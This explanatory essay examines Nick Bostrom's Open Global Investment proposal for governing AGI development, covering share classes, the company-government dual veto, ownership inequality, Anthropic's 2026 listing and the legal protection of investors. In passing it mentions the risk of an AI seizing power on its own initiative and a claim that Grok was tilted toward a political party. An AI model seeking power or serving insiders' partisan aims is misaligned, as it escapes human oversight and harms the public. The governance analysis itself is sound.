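# Nick Bostrom's Open Global Investment model for governing AGI development

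## What Bostrom proposes

Open global investment (OGI) is Nick Bostrom's proposal for organising the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do most of the intellectual work that people do. Companies would build AGI, and people and governments around the world could buy shares in those companies. Each company's host government, the government of its home country, would regulate it and promise not to seize it. Bostrom is a Swedish philosopher who founded and directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford and wrote *Superintelligence* (2014), a book on the dangers of machines far more capable than people.

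In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) offers the model for comparison with others and says he has no great conviction in it. He released the working paper in July 2025 and had revised it to version 1.11 by August, when Ben Pace reposted it on the forum LessWrong, where Bostrom answered readers' objections.

### Why it matters who builds AGI

Bostrom envisions an AGI that could transform the economy, the labour market and national security. It could also cause a catastrophe if its goals turn out wrong or somebody misuses it, and it could give extreme power to whoever controls it. Institutions would be under the most strain during an "intelligence explosion", a period in which AI abilities climb very fast. A governance arrangement therefore has to hold together through that period. It also has to be incentive-compatible, meaning that the people with the power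 to block it have reason to accept it and keep it.

Three other models were already in circulation:

- **Manhattan Project for AGI:** one national government, usually the American, owns and runs the project and races a Chinese counterpart.
- **CERN for AGI:** many governments jointly fund and run a laboratory, as European states do at the physics centre CERN.
- **Intelsat for AGI:** governments hold shares in a treaty organisation and vote roughly in proportion to their investment, as they once did in the satellite consortium Intelsat.

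International projects have serious advocates. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*, for instance, tentatively argues that one would be the most desirable of the feasible options. But all three models require setting up a large new organisation, which OGI mostly avoids.

### The definition, and the reasons for it

Bostrom defines the model as one or more corporations developing AGI under five conditions. Policy encourages wide international shareholding. There is little risk of expropriation, in which a government takes a company or its owners' shares, either openly or through punitive taxes or a forced sale. The companies govern themselves more strictly than companies usually do. They work within a government-defined framework for responsible AI or in partnership with the government. States add international agreements to whatever extent is "desirable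 and feasible".

Shareholding and protection from expropriation make this model distinct. A Manhattan Project for AGI could also follow safety rules, and the government running it could also sign treaties, but it would have no shares to sell to foreign investors such as pension funds.

One of Bostrom's three reasons for wanting AGI built this way is that property law already exists. Courts, investors and officials have long experience with it, and he thinks it may be sturdier than a scheme invented for AGI.

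Another reason for spreading ownership is that it gives powerful people something to lose. An American senator or a foreign finance ministry that has money in the company has a reason to defend the company's property rights. A rival state can buy in instead of resenting its exclusion, which might make it a little less willing to run a dangerous race. Profits and influence would also reach more people than if one government or a few private investors held everything. This reason supports the first, since property law protects a very valuable company only while enough influential people want it to.

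The last reason is feasibility. Bostrom thinks present-day companies, investors and governments could accept OGI, and that work on it could start at once. A model that needs a decade of treaty negotiations would not be much use if AGI is a few years away.

### The example of AGI Corp

Bostrom labels the version with one leading company OGI-1 and the version with several OGI-N, and puts "US" in front if the companies are American. His worked example is US-OGI-1, with an imaginary company called AGI Corp. It has twelve steps:

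1. AGI Corp is an American company with publicly traded shares. It may be an ordinary corporation or a Delaware public benefit corporation, whose charter sets a public mission beside profit.
2. Individuals in the United States and abroad buy shares, and sovereign wealth funds (investment funds that belong to states) buy large blocks. If the company is new to the stock market, it arranges the first sale so that ownership starts out widely spread.
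3. The company may issue several classes of share. All earn profits, but a Class A share carries 1 vote, a Class B share 10 and a Class C share 1,000. The figures are only illustrations of how a company can partly separate profit from control. Anyone in the world might buy Class A, while the company reserves B and C for citizens of countries that accept a responsible-AI framework, and perhaps gives Class C to founders.
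4. Foreign governments and their citizens may buy shares too, strategic rivals included, perhaps up to a limit of 20% for any one country.
5. Cooperating governments help AGI Corp to get well ahead. They can give it subsidies, tax breaks and regulatory waivers, or hold back its competitors, for example by restricting their access to advanced chips.
6. AGI Corp buys competitors and absorbs them. Official favour should make capital cheap for it, and the US government could agree not to enforce antitrust law.
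7. A stronger charter goes beyond what large American companies normally have. The board might meet more often and have its own resources for internal oversight.
8. Charities and other independent bodies with a mission to benefit humanity hold a significant portion of the shares. Some may have owned a stake from the beginning, and others can buy on the open market.
9. The company obeys American law. The government can block a product that it thinks unsafe, halt work on more advanced models until the company meets safety and security standards, and insist on vetting technical staff against espionage.
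10. The company adopts the legal devices that multinationals already use to make expropriation difficult and expensive.
11. Leaders of the US and other governments pledge to respect the company's property and independence, and repeat the pledge from time to time. Bostrom would like to see this in laws and treaties, but thinks that informal promises are better than nothing.
12. As far as security allows, the company places a good share of its data centers in other countries, so that no single government can easily seize them all.

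OGI-N omits steps 5 and 6, so no government picks a champion to absorb the other companies. The result is close to the AI industry as it stood in 2025, but with more shareholders and firmer commitments. Bostrom does not favor either version.

OGI-N requires the host government to show restraint, whereas OGI-1 requires it first to use its power to give one company a commanding lead, perhaps a monopoly, and then to give up much of its power over that company when the company is worth most. A promise to give up that power is harder to believe than a promise of restraint. OGI-1 is also the version furthest from the status quo.

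### An ideal type, for a limited time

Bostrom calls OGI an "ideal type", the sociologist Max Weber's term for a deliberately pure description that real arrangements resemble more or less closely. "Ideal" here means pure rather than best.

Bostrom writes that the arrangements of mid-2025 already largely resembled the Open Global Investment model. Anybody with a brokerage account could buy shares in Alphabet or Meta, although a few people kept control of both. Shares in the leading AI chip designer, the main chip manufacturers and the largest data center operators were also publicly available. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were private, but a large institution from a country friendly to the United States could probably have negotiated a purchase on acceptable terms. Investors from unfriendly countries could still get diluted exposure through listed companies, such as SoftBank, that held stakes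 in the private ones.

Describing the model as close to the status quo is fair for access to profits but much weaker for the rest of the model. Owning a small stake in SoftBank gives an investor no say in how OpenAI trains its systems, and the status quo did not include the special pledges against seizure in Bostrom's example.

Bostrom himself raises an argument that closing the gap would hardly matter, because if AGI leads to wealth on an astronomical scale, almost any stake would be enough, or even none. Suppose one slightly generous investor ends up with 1,000 galaxies and gives away 0.1% of them, which is one galaxy. Divided among eight billion people, its hundred billion or so stars come to about a dozen solar systems each.

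Bostrom rightly doesn't rely much on this argument. The bonanza may never come. Some of what people and states want is to have more than others, and no amount of resources can satisfy that. Hypothetical philanthropy will also do little to reassure a government worried about falling behind, whereas shares with a visible price might. This last point matters most for OGI, because the model has to influence how people behave before anybody knows how AGI turns out.

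If the status quo is already close to OGI, the practical advice is partly to leave things alone. Bostrom writes that favouring OGI could mean pushing for wider shareholding, but "perhaps more importantly" it could mean resisting nationalization and other steps away from the model.

Bostrom intends OGI only for the period between the present and full superintelligence. After that, he expects that people may have to rethink government from the ground up, possibly with superintelligent advisers. OGI would still matter in the longer run by getting the world to that point with less conflict and by setting the starting conditions for the next system.

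Investors will value a pledge against seizure only if they expect it to last, but Bostrom expects the basic rules to be open to revision again just when AGI shares pay off most. The example doesn't specify when shareholders' rights would lapse or what would replace them. The arrangement is meant to be temporary, but it may be difficult to end once it has created the richest owners in history.

### Safety rules and the speed of regulation

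Bostrom's model combines an ownership structure with government regulation of AI, but he does not specify the regulations because they are not unique to OGI. Somebody has to decide which tests a dangerous model must pass, whoever owns the laboratory, and a safety standard written for a listed company could work nearly as well for a state project.

Under Bostrom's proposal, the host government would set safety standards and monitor development. Other countries would regulate AI products within their borders, ideally under an international framework that provides basic safeguards everywhere. The company could refuse to sell something harmful. A public benefit charter would give its board more room to sacrifice profit, although American law already gives ordinary boards considerable latitude.

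This division of labour keeps the proposal short. It also means that one can infer very little from OGI alone about how safe AGI development would be, because US-OGI could have strict licensing or no safety rules.

Any regulation may come too late, because officials need time to draft, vet and adopt it. In a "fast takeoff", where AI goes quickly from human level to far beyond it, the technology would advance faster than they could regulate it. Bostrom compares the situation to a military campaign, which nobody can run by issuing regulatory codes, because commanders in the field have to use judgment. The faster AI develops, the more the outcome depends on the character and competence of the few people in key positions.

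Bostrom proposes unusually close contact between the company and the government. In the mildest version, the company would meet regularly with a task force of technical experts and senior officials, joined by leaders of Congress and the President when the stakes are high. For closer oversight, the government could place representatives inside the company, or an oversight board could monitor it continuously. The closest arrangement would be a public-private partnership.

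Government officials working inside the company would learn about a dangerous result the same day, rather than from a report months later. The United States already does something similar with arms makers, placing government employees in contractors' plants to check production and quality. But those inspectors can check a part against a written specification, and no such specification exists for AGI.

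Contact alone doesn't give officials the authority to act, either. A task force that hears alarming news can order an immediate halt only if the law already allows it, so lawmakers still have to pass emergency powers in advance, through the same slow process. As the government gets more involved, the company also drifts toward soft nationalization, where it stays privately owned but the state closely controls it. Bostrom accepts that shareholders might then need extra protection. The dual veto he describes, in which the company and the government can each stop a dangerous step, also weakens if the two come to think and act as one.

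### Is the model too modest?

Algon (2025) summarised the debate in *Open Global Investment*, written for the site aisafety.info. One set of complaints Algon reports is that OGI changes too little, doesn't deal with rogue AI, and doesn't build toward a pause.

A LessWrong reader objected that several large companies are already racing toward superhuman AI, so naming the situation seemed to amount to "let the companies do as they will". Bostrom replied that this is not quite right. Under OGI the government regulates companies, possibly as far as soft nationalization. In the other models it runs the project itself or hands it to an international body. Algon also distinguishes OGI from the status quo, rating the ability to enforce safety standards as "medium" under OGI and "low" under the status quo, though much of that comparison is Algon's own judgment.

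A second reader raised a stronger objection. This reader wanted governments to restrict profitable but harmful uses of AI and to pay for beneficial ones. Bostrom answered that OGI is compatible with all of that. The reader agreed that the definition of OGI allows it, but pointed out that Bostrom also praises OGI for needing no massive public funding and for being agreeable to the companies. A version with heavy spending and strict limits on profit would lose both advantages. Bostrom replied that governments may buy shares but need not, and that companies would rather have governments as investors than be shut down or nationalized. This answers the concern about funding but not the one about strict limits, which companies would presumably fight. The paper's case for feasibility therefore applies only to a version of OGI that is easy to adopt, not to a more demanding one.

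Bostrom concedes that OGI "doesn't particularly address" the risk of an AI trying to seize power on its own initiative. He says this concern is common to all of the governance models, and adds that OGI at least has two parties able to refuse a risky system. His reply is sound against the Manhattan, CERN and Intelsat models, since a change of owner doesn't make an AI controllable. But it fails against proposals to halt development before superintelligence. As one participant in the discussion pointed out, such an agreement deals with the danger directly, because nobody builds the dangerous system.

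Other readers wanted to stop AGI completely. One wrote that "the only safe AGI is no AGI" and accused Bostrom of helping to bring about the extinction he had warned of. Bostrom agreed that OGI is the wrong model for anyone who wants to stop AGI, and said that he takes no position in the paper on whether AGI is desirable. But he said in the thread that he thinks AI is more likely to be aligned (to have the goals its makers intend) than to be shut down.

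He also argued that the reader's own life expectancy is probably longer with AGI than without it, even if the chance of alignment is quite small. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose a person has 40 years left, and AGI comes in 5 years and then either kills everyone or, with probability *p*, gives this person another 1,000 years. The expected remaining life is then 5 + 1,000*p* years, which exceeds 40 if *p* is above 3.5%. The reader replied that humanity cannot bet again after losing once, and that nobody has the right to take such a bet on behalf of people who never agreed to it, even at 99 to 1. The calculation doesn't address either objection, because it counts only the years of people now alive. Bostrom himself had said that this perspective leaves out much that is relevant.

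In practice, OGI would not be neutral on whether to build AGI, though a paper on how to build it can reasonably set that question aside. If millions of people and dozens of governments own AGI shares, they have a financial reason to oppose seizure of the company, as Bostrom intends, and the same reason to oppose a long halt to development. The host government could still legally order a halt, but it would have to do so against a much larger group of people with money at stake.

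## Who would own and control the company

Bostrom argues that OGI would be fairer than an American state project because people worldwide could share in the profits and the decisions. His figures give some support to the claim about profits. The claim about decisions is much weaker, because the shares a company sells to the public can carry rights to most of its profits but almost none of the votes.

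### The fairness argument in numbers

A US government project would exclude about 95.8% of the world's people and 74% of the world economy, or 85% after adjusting for differences in prices. Bostrom adds that even Americans might not control it. Only a handful of congressional leaders knew about the original Manhattan Project while it was under way, and Vice President Harry Truman learned of it only after Franklin Roosevelt died.

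Bostrom then compares the Gini coefficients of the two models. This measure of inequality runs from 0, where everyone holds the same amount, to nearly 1, where one person holds everything. It is based on a curve that ranks people from poorest to richest and shows the share of the total held by everyone up to each point. If *B* is the area under that curve, the Gini is 1 − 2*B*. When a fraction *p* of people share everything equally and the rest have nothing, the area is a triangle of size *p*/2, so the Gini is 1 − *p*. For an American state project, *p* is 0.042, which gives a Gini of about 0.96. For OGI, Bostrom uses the Gini of world stock ownership, which he puts at perhaps 0.90 to 0.92.

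That estimate is uncertain. Bostrom starts from the Gini of world wealth, 0.889, and raises it a little because shares are more concentrated than other wealth. He may not have raised it enough, since a great many people own no shares at all. If a fraction *q* of humanity owns shares and the Gini among those owners is *g*, the overall Gini is 1 − *q*(1 − *g*). If a quarter of humanity owns shares, counting pensions, and *g* is 0.8, the result is 0.95. Those inputs are invented, but they don't seem extreme. If only a fifth of humanity owns shares, the result is 0.96 and OGI has no lead.

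Bostrom also assumes that AGI Corp's owners would resemble stockholders in general, but founders, staff and early backers usually own much of a young technology company. If a handful of insiders hold a fraction *f* of the company and everyone else's holdings follow Bostrom's estimate *G*, the Gini coefficient becomes 1 − (1 − *f*)(1 − *G*). Across his range of estimates, the insiders would have to hold between 48% and 58% of the company before OGI's Gini matched the state project's. His estimate of *G* is a bigger problem than this assumption.

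The comparison also assumes that a state project would share nothing abroad. If it gave a tenth of its value equally to everyone on Earth, its Gini would fall to 0.9 × 0.958, or 0.86, which is lower than Bostrom's figure for OGI. Giving away 4% to 6% would be enough to match OGI's figure. But OGI's owners could also give away a tenth, which would lower their Gini to between 0.81 and 0.83. The ranking therefore depends on how much each project would give away, which the Gini figures don't predict. Bostrom expects taxes on AGI profits to favor OGI further, although the American part of those taxes would go to Americans, the same 4.2% of the world's population who would benefit from a US state project.

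A simpler version of the argument survives all this: foreigners can buy into AGI Corp but not into a state project.

### Profits without votes

Bostrom applies his Gini figures to influence as well as money, which is valid only if votes are proportional to shares. They aren't in his own example, where AGI Corp issues 98 Class A shares with one vote each, one Class B share with ten votes and one Class C share with a thousand. The Class C owner has 1% of the profits and 1,000 of the 1,108 votes, or 90%. The Class A owners have 98% of the profits and 9% of the votes. Bostrom would prefer a company to spread both profits and votes widely, but the definition of OGI doesn't require it.

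Even where every share has one vote, fund managers cast many of the votes on behalf of savers. BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street together control about a quarter of the votes in the large American companies in the S&P 500. Bostrom compares this to representative democracy, in which citizens also delegate their power. The comparison is loose because savers who dislike how a fund votes can move their money but can't vote the manager out.

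### Anthropic's listing and present ownership

Several leading AI companies were still private in 2025. Bostrom explained that companies usually list their shares to get cheaper capital and to let early investors sell, but private investors were giving these companies all the money they needed. He put the cost of complying with the rules for a large listed company at around $100 million a year, which hardly matters at this scale. The serious drawbacks of listing were disclosing secrets to competitors, exposure to lawsuits and activist investors, and the possible loss of founder control. Executives would also have to justify unusual decisions to Wall Street, such as giving up billions of dollars because they saw a 40% chance that their AI models were conscious. Bostrom expected private money to run short once the companies needed hundreds of billions of dollars.

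Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reached that scale in 2026. In *Anthropic After the IPO*, Zinner (2026) counts roughly $900 billion of long-term commitments, nearly all for computing power and infrastructure. The company listed on Nasdaq on November 19. It offered 980 million shares at $83 each, or about $81 billion in total (Anthropic, 2026). That beat the record the rocket company SpaceX set in June, as The Business Times reported in *Anthropic valued at US$1.5 trillion...* (2026).

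EconoTimes' *GIC Plans to Stay Invested in Anthropic After Nasdaq IPO* (2026) reports that the stock closed its first day at $97.17. The company was then worth just under $1.8 trillion, including shares that Anthropic may still have to issue, according to CNA's *GIC, one of Anthropic’s largest investors, to stay invested beyond IPO* (2026). The 980 million shares were therefore about 5% of the company. When the offering closed, Anthropic (2026) announced that the underwriting banks had bought another 147 million shares and that seven chip and cloud companies had bought $26 billion of non-voting stock.

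Bostrom had suggested that founders afraid of losing control could use several share classes and a public benefit charter. Anthropic did both. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) sets out five classes, which Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, describes in more detail:

| Class | Main holders | Share of profits | Votes |
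|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders | Yes | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of the general vote in total |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | Yes | None, except where the law requires them |
| F (one share) | A company belonging to the seven co-founders | No | 50.1% of the general vote |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | No | Elects a majority of the board |
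| E | Employees other than the co-founders | No | Limited matters only |

In the filing, Anthropic warned Class A holders that their votes would usually make no difference to shareholder decisions. But if most of the founders can't agree on how to cast their 50.1% of the vote, it is divided in the same proportions as the Class A votes. The founders' voting share lapses once their holding company has had fewer than three of the seven as members for 90 days.

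If *f* is 0.501 and the other votes follow Bostrom's estimate for world stock ownership, the formula for insiders gives a Gini of 0.95 to 0.96 for these votes, practically the same as for a state project in which every American has an equal say. Even that understates how concentrated control of Anthropic is, because a bloc with 50.1% of the votes wins every general vote.

Profits are more widely spread. *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Amazon holds 14.6% of the outstanding stock and Google 13.4%, and that savers in many countries own part of those two companies. The co-founders have about 240 million Class A shares each, which together make up roughly an eighth of the outstanding stock, more than the public offering sold. The co-founders' combined stake is far below the level at which OGI would lose its lead on Bostrom's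 numbers, although staff and early investors hold a good deal more.

Foreign states are also among the owners. CNA describes GIC, a Singaporean sovereign wealth fund, as one of Anthropic's largest investors, and Fitzgerald (2026) reports in *Abu Dhabi's MGX emerges as major winner in Anthropic IPO* that MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company, gained a large amount. An investment arm of the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC bought non-voting shares, and none of these investors can outvote the founders.

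Amazon and Google have leverage over Anthropic that doesn't depend on votes. Anthropic has promised to spend at least $121.3 billion with Google and $110 billion with Amazon, however much it uses. Sales through cloud marketplaces, chiefly those of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, brought in about 44% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Zinner points out that suppliers' contracts give them rights that their shares don't, but cautions that this isn't evidence of pressure on Anthropic.

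SpaceX owns SpaceXAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, so ordinary investors have been able to buy into it since SpaceX listed in June. Elon Musk keeps significant voting power at SpaceX through a second class of shares, according to the brokerage Webull, which also says Mark Zuckerberg holds about 60% of the votes at Meta. OpenAI was still private in June 2026, when Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) predicted that it would probably publish its listing documents before Anthropic set a price for its shares.

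Investors seem willing to accept shares with little voting power. According to figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter, cited by Lichtenberg, 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States in 2025 had more than one share class. Since 1980, technology companies with more than one share class have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years. Investors therefore probably won't pressure companies to share control, so a government that wants OGI to include shared control would have to require it.

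### Does the dual veto hold?

Bostrom's dual veto doesn't need shareholders to have much power, only a company and a host government that can each stop a dangerous step.

A second veto helps to the extent that its holder makes different mistakes from the first holder. Suppose the company and the government would each wrongly approve 30% of dangerous systems. If their errors are independent, 9% of dangerous systems would get past both, but if they always make the same errors, 30% would, the same as with a single veto.

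The dual veto remains under founder control, since seven founders can refuse to release a system just as a million shareholders can. The founders may also find it easier to give up the revenue. But the company's veto then depends on the judgment of a few people, who have usually spent years arguing that their company should build the technology.

Anthropic's trust is supposed to provide more independent judgment. Its five seats are for trustees with no financial interest in the company, who choose their own successors. One seat was vacant at the time of the listing. The trustees elect four of the seven directors, and the general vote, which the founders control, fills the other three seats. However, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and he thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an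 AI safety body. loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, adds that the trust agreement isn't public. In October 2026, one of the four board seats filled by the trust was also empty, and the chief executive could break a tied board vote.

OpenAI's experience shows that a company's formal safeguards can be hard to use. Its board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, on November 17, 2023. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) recounts that Altman returned four days later, after an employee revolt and heavy pressure from investors, and that most of the directors who had dismissed him were leaving the board. The dispute was about trust in Altman, not a particular dangerous system, but directors who blocked a valuable product would face the same kind of pressure. OGI could increase that pressure by adding shareholders.

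Government control is a bigger threat to the dual veto because it leaves only one decision-maker. Bostrom accepts that giving the government a "golden share", which lets its holder veto or make certain decisions, can amount to soft nationalization. In US-OGI-1, the company would also owe its dominant position to government favor, so its directors would have good reason to go along with what the government wants.

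If several companies are developing AGI, one that refuses to build a dangerous system stops only its own version, and Bostrom concedes that a competitor may build one instead. Only the host government can stop them all. The company's veto is therefore most valuable in OGI-1, the single-company version of the model, where it is also least likely to be independent.

### Founders, early investors and insiders

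Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for an early design for digital money, objected on LessWrong that OGI legitimizes a huge windfall for the founders and early investors of AGI companies. Dai thinks these people have made human extinction more likely and should not get extra influence over the future for it. Dai had declined to invest in Anthropic when it was worth $1 billion. At the offer price in November 2026, the company was worth about 1,500 times as much, though later share issues would have diluted an early stake. Dai also recalled that the manager of a separate investment vehicle would have held the votes, so early backers too would have received profits without control.

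Bostrom replied that the existing economy rarely ties rewards to effects on extinction risk, and that there should be a presumption against confiscating what people earned under the rules of the time. Society could instead adjust how much it praises people. It could also tax the largest fortunes more, for example with an extra 10% tax on income or capital gains above $1 trillion or 1% of GDP. Rates close to 100% would count as confiscation, which OGI rules out.

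This is a reasonable defense of settled property rules, but the illustrative tax would do little to address Dai's complaint. At $83 a share, each Anthropic co-founder's holding was worth about $20 billion, far below either threshold. Each has pledged to give away 80% of it, which would reduce their wealth but not their power, because the founders' controlling share doesn't shrink when they give away their other stock. Another reader wanted to dilute or redistribute the early holdings on a massive scale. That would meet Dai's objection, but it would break the promise against expropriation that makes OGI distinctive.

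A third participant worried that investing in a company makes people less willing to criticize it or campaign for rules that would lower its value. Investors lose money if such rules pass, and private companies may shut critics out of later funding rounds. A stock market listing prevents that exclusion, since nobody needs Anthropic's permission to buy shares on Nasdaq, but it also gives many more people a financial reason not to campaign for such rules.

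Insiders might also take benefits that never appear as profit. One reader accused xAI, SpaceXAI's predecessor, of tilting Grok toward the Republican Party, and feared that the builders of a superintelligence might make it serve them over everyone else, including their own shareholders. Bostrom answered that officials, university heads and charity executives abuse their positions too. He said this counts against OGI only if there is reason to think companies are worse, which may depend on how much one trusts the particular people in charge. That is a fair reply when comparing OGI with a state project, but the risk of insider abuse still undercuts the Gini argument, because if insiders can steer the AI itself, a list of shareholders no longer shows who benefits.

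A related complaint is that a company run for its shareholders is the wrong body to handle a danger to everyone. Bostrom answers that AGI would affect shareholders well beyond their dividends, so they would care about more than profit. He is right that they would have no use for dividends after a catastrophe. But each shareholder bears only a tiny part of the harm to humanity, and at Anthropic ordinary shareholders couldn't impose their caution even if they all agreed. Anthropic's legal duty to balance profit against the public benefit is more useful here, although its directors decide where the balance lies.

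### People with nothing to invest

Bostrom concedes that people in poor countries would have very little influence under OGI, but argues that they would plausibly have even less under an American state project or a closely held company. States, charities and religious organizations could also buy shares on these people's behalf and let them decide how to vote.

The results so far are mixed. GIC and MGX come from two of the world's richest small states. Anthropic has put 846.8 million shares, about 5% of the company, into its own Public Benefit Fund, but these are non-voting Class N shares. Rijo (2026) found in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that the chief executive, Dario Amodei, votes the shares held by two other charities. Charitable ownership of this kind can spread money without creating the independent voters Bostrom had in mind.

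Several proposals would have governments buy AI shares for their citizens. Bostrom cites L. Epstein's *Lead, Own, Share* (2025), which calls for sovereign wealth funds for transformative AI, and other papers that favor borrowing to invest. The shares would serve as insurance. If AI replaces workers, wages and the taxes on them fall, but AI shares should rise, and the state can use the gains to support people who lost their jobs. Borrowing makes the shares affordable at the start but adds risk later. A government that borrows $100 billion at 4% would be $6 billion ahead after a year if the shares returned 10%, but $34 billion behind if they fell by 30%.

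A fund that held a tenth of AGI Corp for all of humanity would lower OGI's Gini to between 0.81 and 0.83, the same as sharing a tenth of the value among everyone. At Anthropic's first-day value, that stake would cost nearly $180 billion. A national fund would help only its own citizens, and the countries with the most people left out have the least money to spend on one.

One LessWrong reader suggested that governments buy only existing shares on the stock market, so that the companies don't get more money to speed up AI. In Anthropic's public offering, by contrast, the company received about $91.6 billion of the $93.5 billion that investors paid. Buying from other investors avoids funding the company directly, but heavy buying would still push up the share price and help the company raise more money the next time it issued shares.

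Public funds would also get little control by buying the shares now on sale. A fund that owned every Class A share in Anthropic would still be outvoted by the founders in a general vote. Bostrom lists other ways for a foreign government to exert influence, including regulating AI products at home, putting diplomatic pressure on Washington, and suing in American courts if a public benefit corporation neglects its mission. These look more useful than the shares for a country that wants a say in how companies develop AGI.

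## Whether investors could trust the host government

If the founders can always outvote the other shareholders, those shareholders own little more than a claim on future profits. Under OGI, that claim is worth most when the host government has the strongest reason to seize it. The model therefore works only if foreign investors believe the government would still honor their shares at that point.

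Investors don't need to be certain that the government would respect their ownership. As an invented example, suppose a pension fund puts $100 into AGI Corp. It sees a 10% chance that the company builds AGI, which would make the stake worth $2,000, and expects to have $50 left otherwise. The stake is worth $245 on average. If the fund also sees a 60% chance that the government would seize a successful company and pay back only the original $100, the average falls to $131, which is still more than the fund invested.

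A rival government, by contrast, would hold shares as a substitute for its own AGI, so it would care mostly about the case in which AGI Corp succeeds. On these figures, it would probably lose its shares in that case.

### Why AGI companies are more exposed than arms makers

Bostrom compares AGI companies to Lockheed Martin, Boeing and other private companies that make American weapons. The US government normally owns no shares in them, but it controls them more tightly than it controls most businesses, partly because it is their main customer.

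The US government also has legal powers that could reach an AGI company. Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950 to boost production for the Korean War, according to Bloomberg Government's *The Cold War Era Law at the Center of Hegseth’s Anthropic Threat* (2026). The Act lets the President make companies accept government orders and fill them first. In extreme cases, the government can also control prices. Arms export rules limit the technology and information that a company may share with foreigners. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of federal agencies, can block a foreigner from buying a controlling stake and sometimes a large minority stake. It can also approve the purchase on condition that the investor gives up votes or access to information.

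OGI invites strategic rivals of the United States to buy large blocks of shares, but CFIUS, the US committee that reviews foreign investment for national security risks, exists to stop some of those purchases. Bostrom accepts that investors from countries under sanctions, or on bad terms with the United States, might need special waivers.

Arms makers have protected themselves fairly well by lobbying, hiring former officials and spreading their factories across politically important districts. AGI companies could try the same, but Bostrom expects them to be more vulnerable because their profits could be enormous and they could become central to national security. They would also employ few people for their size, so a senator would have less reason to defend a data center than a factory with thousands of jobs. Voters might also blame them for putting others out of work.

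He adds that an AGI company might avoid a shutdown by warning that China would get ahead. That warning offers less protection against nationalization, because a government could seize the company to compete with China.

### Property law compared with treaties

In an appendix on legal foundations, Bostrom argues that American property law may be a more reliable basis for international participation than the treaties that would establish a CERN or Intelsat for AGI. The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution requires due process and just compensation when the government takes property, and foreign shareholders can sue under it. Treaties offer much weaker protection. If Congress later passes a statute that contradicts a treaty, American courts follow the statute, and some treaties have no force in those courts until Congress passes a law to carry them out.

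Bostrom gives two main examples of broken agreements. In 1943 and 1944, Franklin Roosevelt and Winston Churchill agreed in writing to cooperate on atomic energy, including after the war. Congress ended the cooperation by passing the McMahon Act in 1946, and Britain had to develop its own bomb at great expense. In 1868, the Treaty of Fort Laramie guaranteed the Black Hills of South Dakota to the Sioux, but the US military seized the land in 1876–77, after prospectors found gold. The Supreme Court awarded the Sioux about $100 million in 1980. They have refused the money because they want the land, and the fund has grown with interest to around $2 billion.

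Both examples help OGI less than they seem to. The Sioux won their award under the Fifth Amendment, so the case also shows that property law can leave an owner with only money, paid a century late. The agreements between Roosevelt and Churchill were promises between leaders rather than treaties, much like the informal pledges that Bostrom suggests for AGI Corp.

Bostrom also lists exceptions to the protection of property, including Congress's cancellation of "gold clauses" during the Great Depression. These clauses entitled creditors to payment in gold or its value, and after the government devalued the dollar, the holder of a $10,000 bond with such a clause claimed about $16,900. Bostrom says the Supreme Court upheld the cancellation in *Perry v. United States* (1935), but it did so in a companion case, *Norman v. Baltimore & Ohio Railroad*, which concerned private contracts. In *Perry*,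 which concerned the government's own bonds, the court held that Congress had exceeded its powers but awarded the bondholder nothing because he had not proved a loss. This should worry an AGI investor more than Bostrom's version does, because it shows that an investor can be right about the law and still receive no compensation.

The other exception is the internment of Japanese Americans during the Second World War. Many lost property because they couldn't look after it from the camps. In 1944 the Supreme Court upheld the orders excluding them from their home areas, and in 1988 Congress approved payments of $20,000 to each survivor.

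Bostrom is probably right that property law is more dependable than a treaty in normal times. But the exceptions he cites occurred during a depression and a war, and a government may well see the arrival of AGI as a comparable emergency.

### What the Fifth Amendment doesn't cover

The Fifth Amendment allows the government to seize a company if it pays compensation, which courts usually set at the market value on the day of the taking. At its price on the first day of trading, Anthropic would have cost just under $1.8 trillion, roughly a quarter of annual federal spending. The government could also follow this rule and still pay too little. Bostrom proposes that officials work inside AGI Corp. They might learn of a breakthrough before the share price reflected it, and the government could then buy everyone out at the old price.

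Regulation can destroy a share's value without the shareholder being paid anything. American courts usually use a test from *Penn Central Transportation Co. v. New York City* (1978) to decide whether a regulation amounts to a taking. They weigh the economic harm to the owner, the owner's reasonable expectations when investing, and the character of the government's action. In that case, the city had refused to let the owners of Grand Central Terminal build an office tower on top of it. The tower would have earned them at least $3 million a year in rent, but the Supreme Court ruled that the city owed them nothing.

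Suppose the government bans AGI Corp from selling its best model and the shares fall by 90%. If the shareholders sued for compensation, the severity of the harm would help their case. But they would probably lose, because they bought into a technology that everyone knew the government might restrict, and a safety rule looks quite unlike a seizure. Anthropic gives investors this kind of notice in its listing documents, which warn of "disproportionate regulatory action" (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*).

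If protection were so strong that shareholders could demand compensation for every costly safety rule, the government might have to pay hundreds of billions of dollars to stop a dangerous model. OGI needs a government that can halt the company without paying a large sum, but investors also need assurance that it can't use that power to take the company for little money. A ban on sales followed by a low offer for the company could look like either a safety measure or a seizure. Investors would find punitive taxes even harder to challenge, because American courts almost never treat a tax as a taking.

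Rival states have the least protection. The Supreme Court held in *Russian Volunteer Fleet v. United States* (1931) that the Fifth Amendment covers the property of "alien friends", which excludes wartime enemies. Even in peacetime, the President can declare a national emergency and freeze a foreign state's assets under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. The state would still own its AGI Corp shares but could not sell them or collect dividends. Bostrom mentions this law, noting that courts have often reviewed such measures and that some owners later received compensation. But a government that had given up its own AGI program in exchange for the shares would need them during the crisis, and compensation might come only years later.

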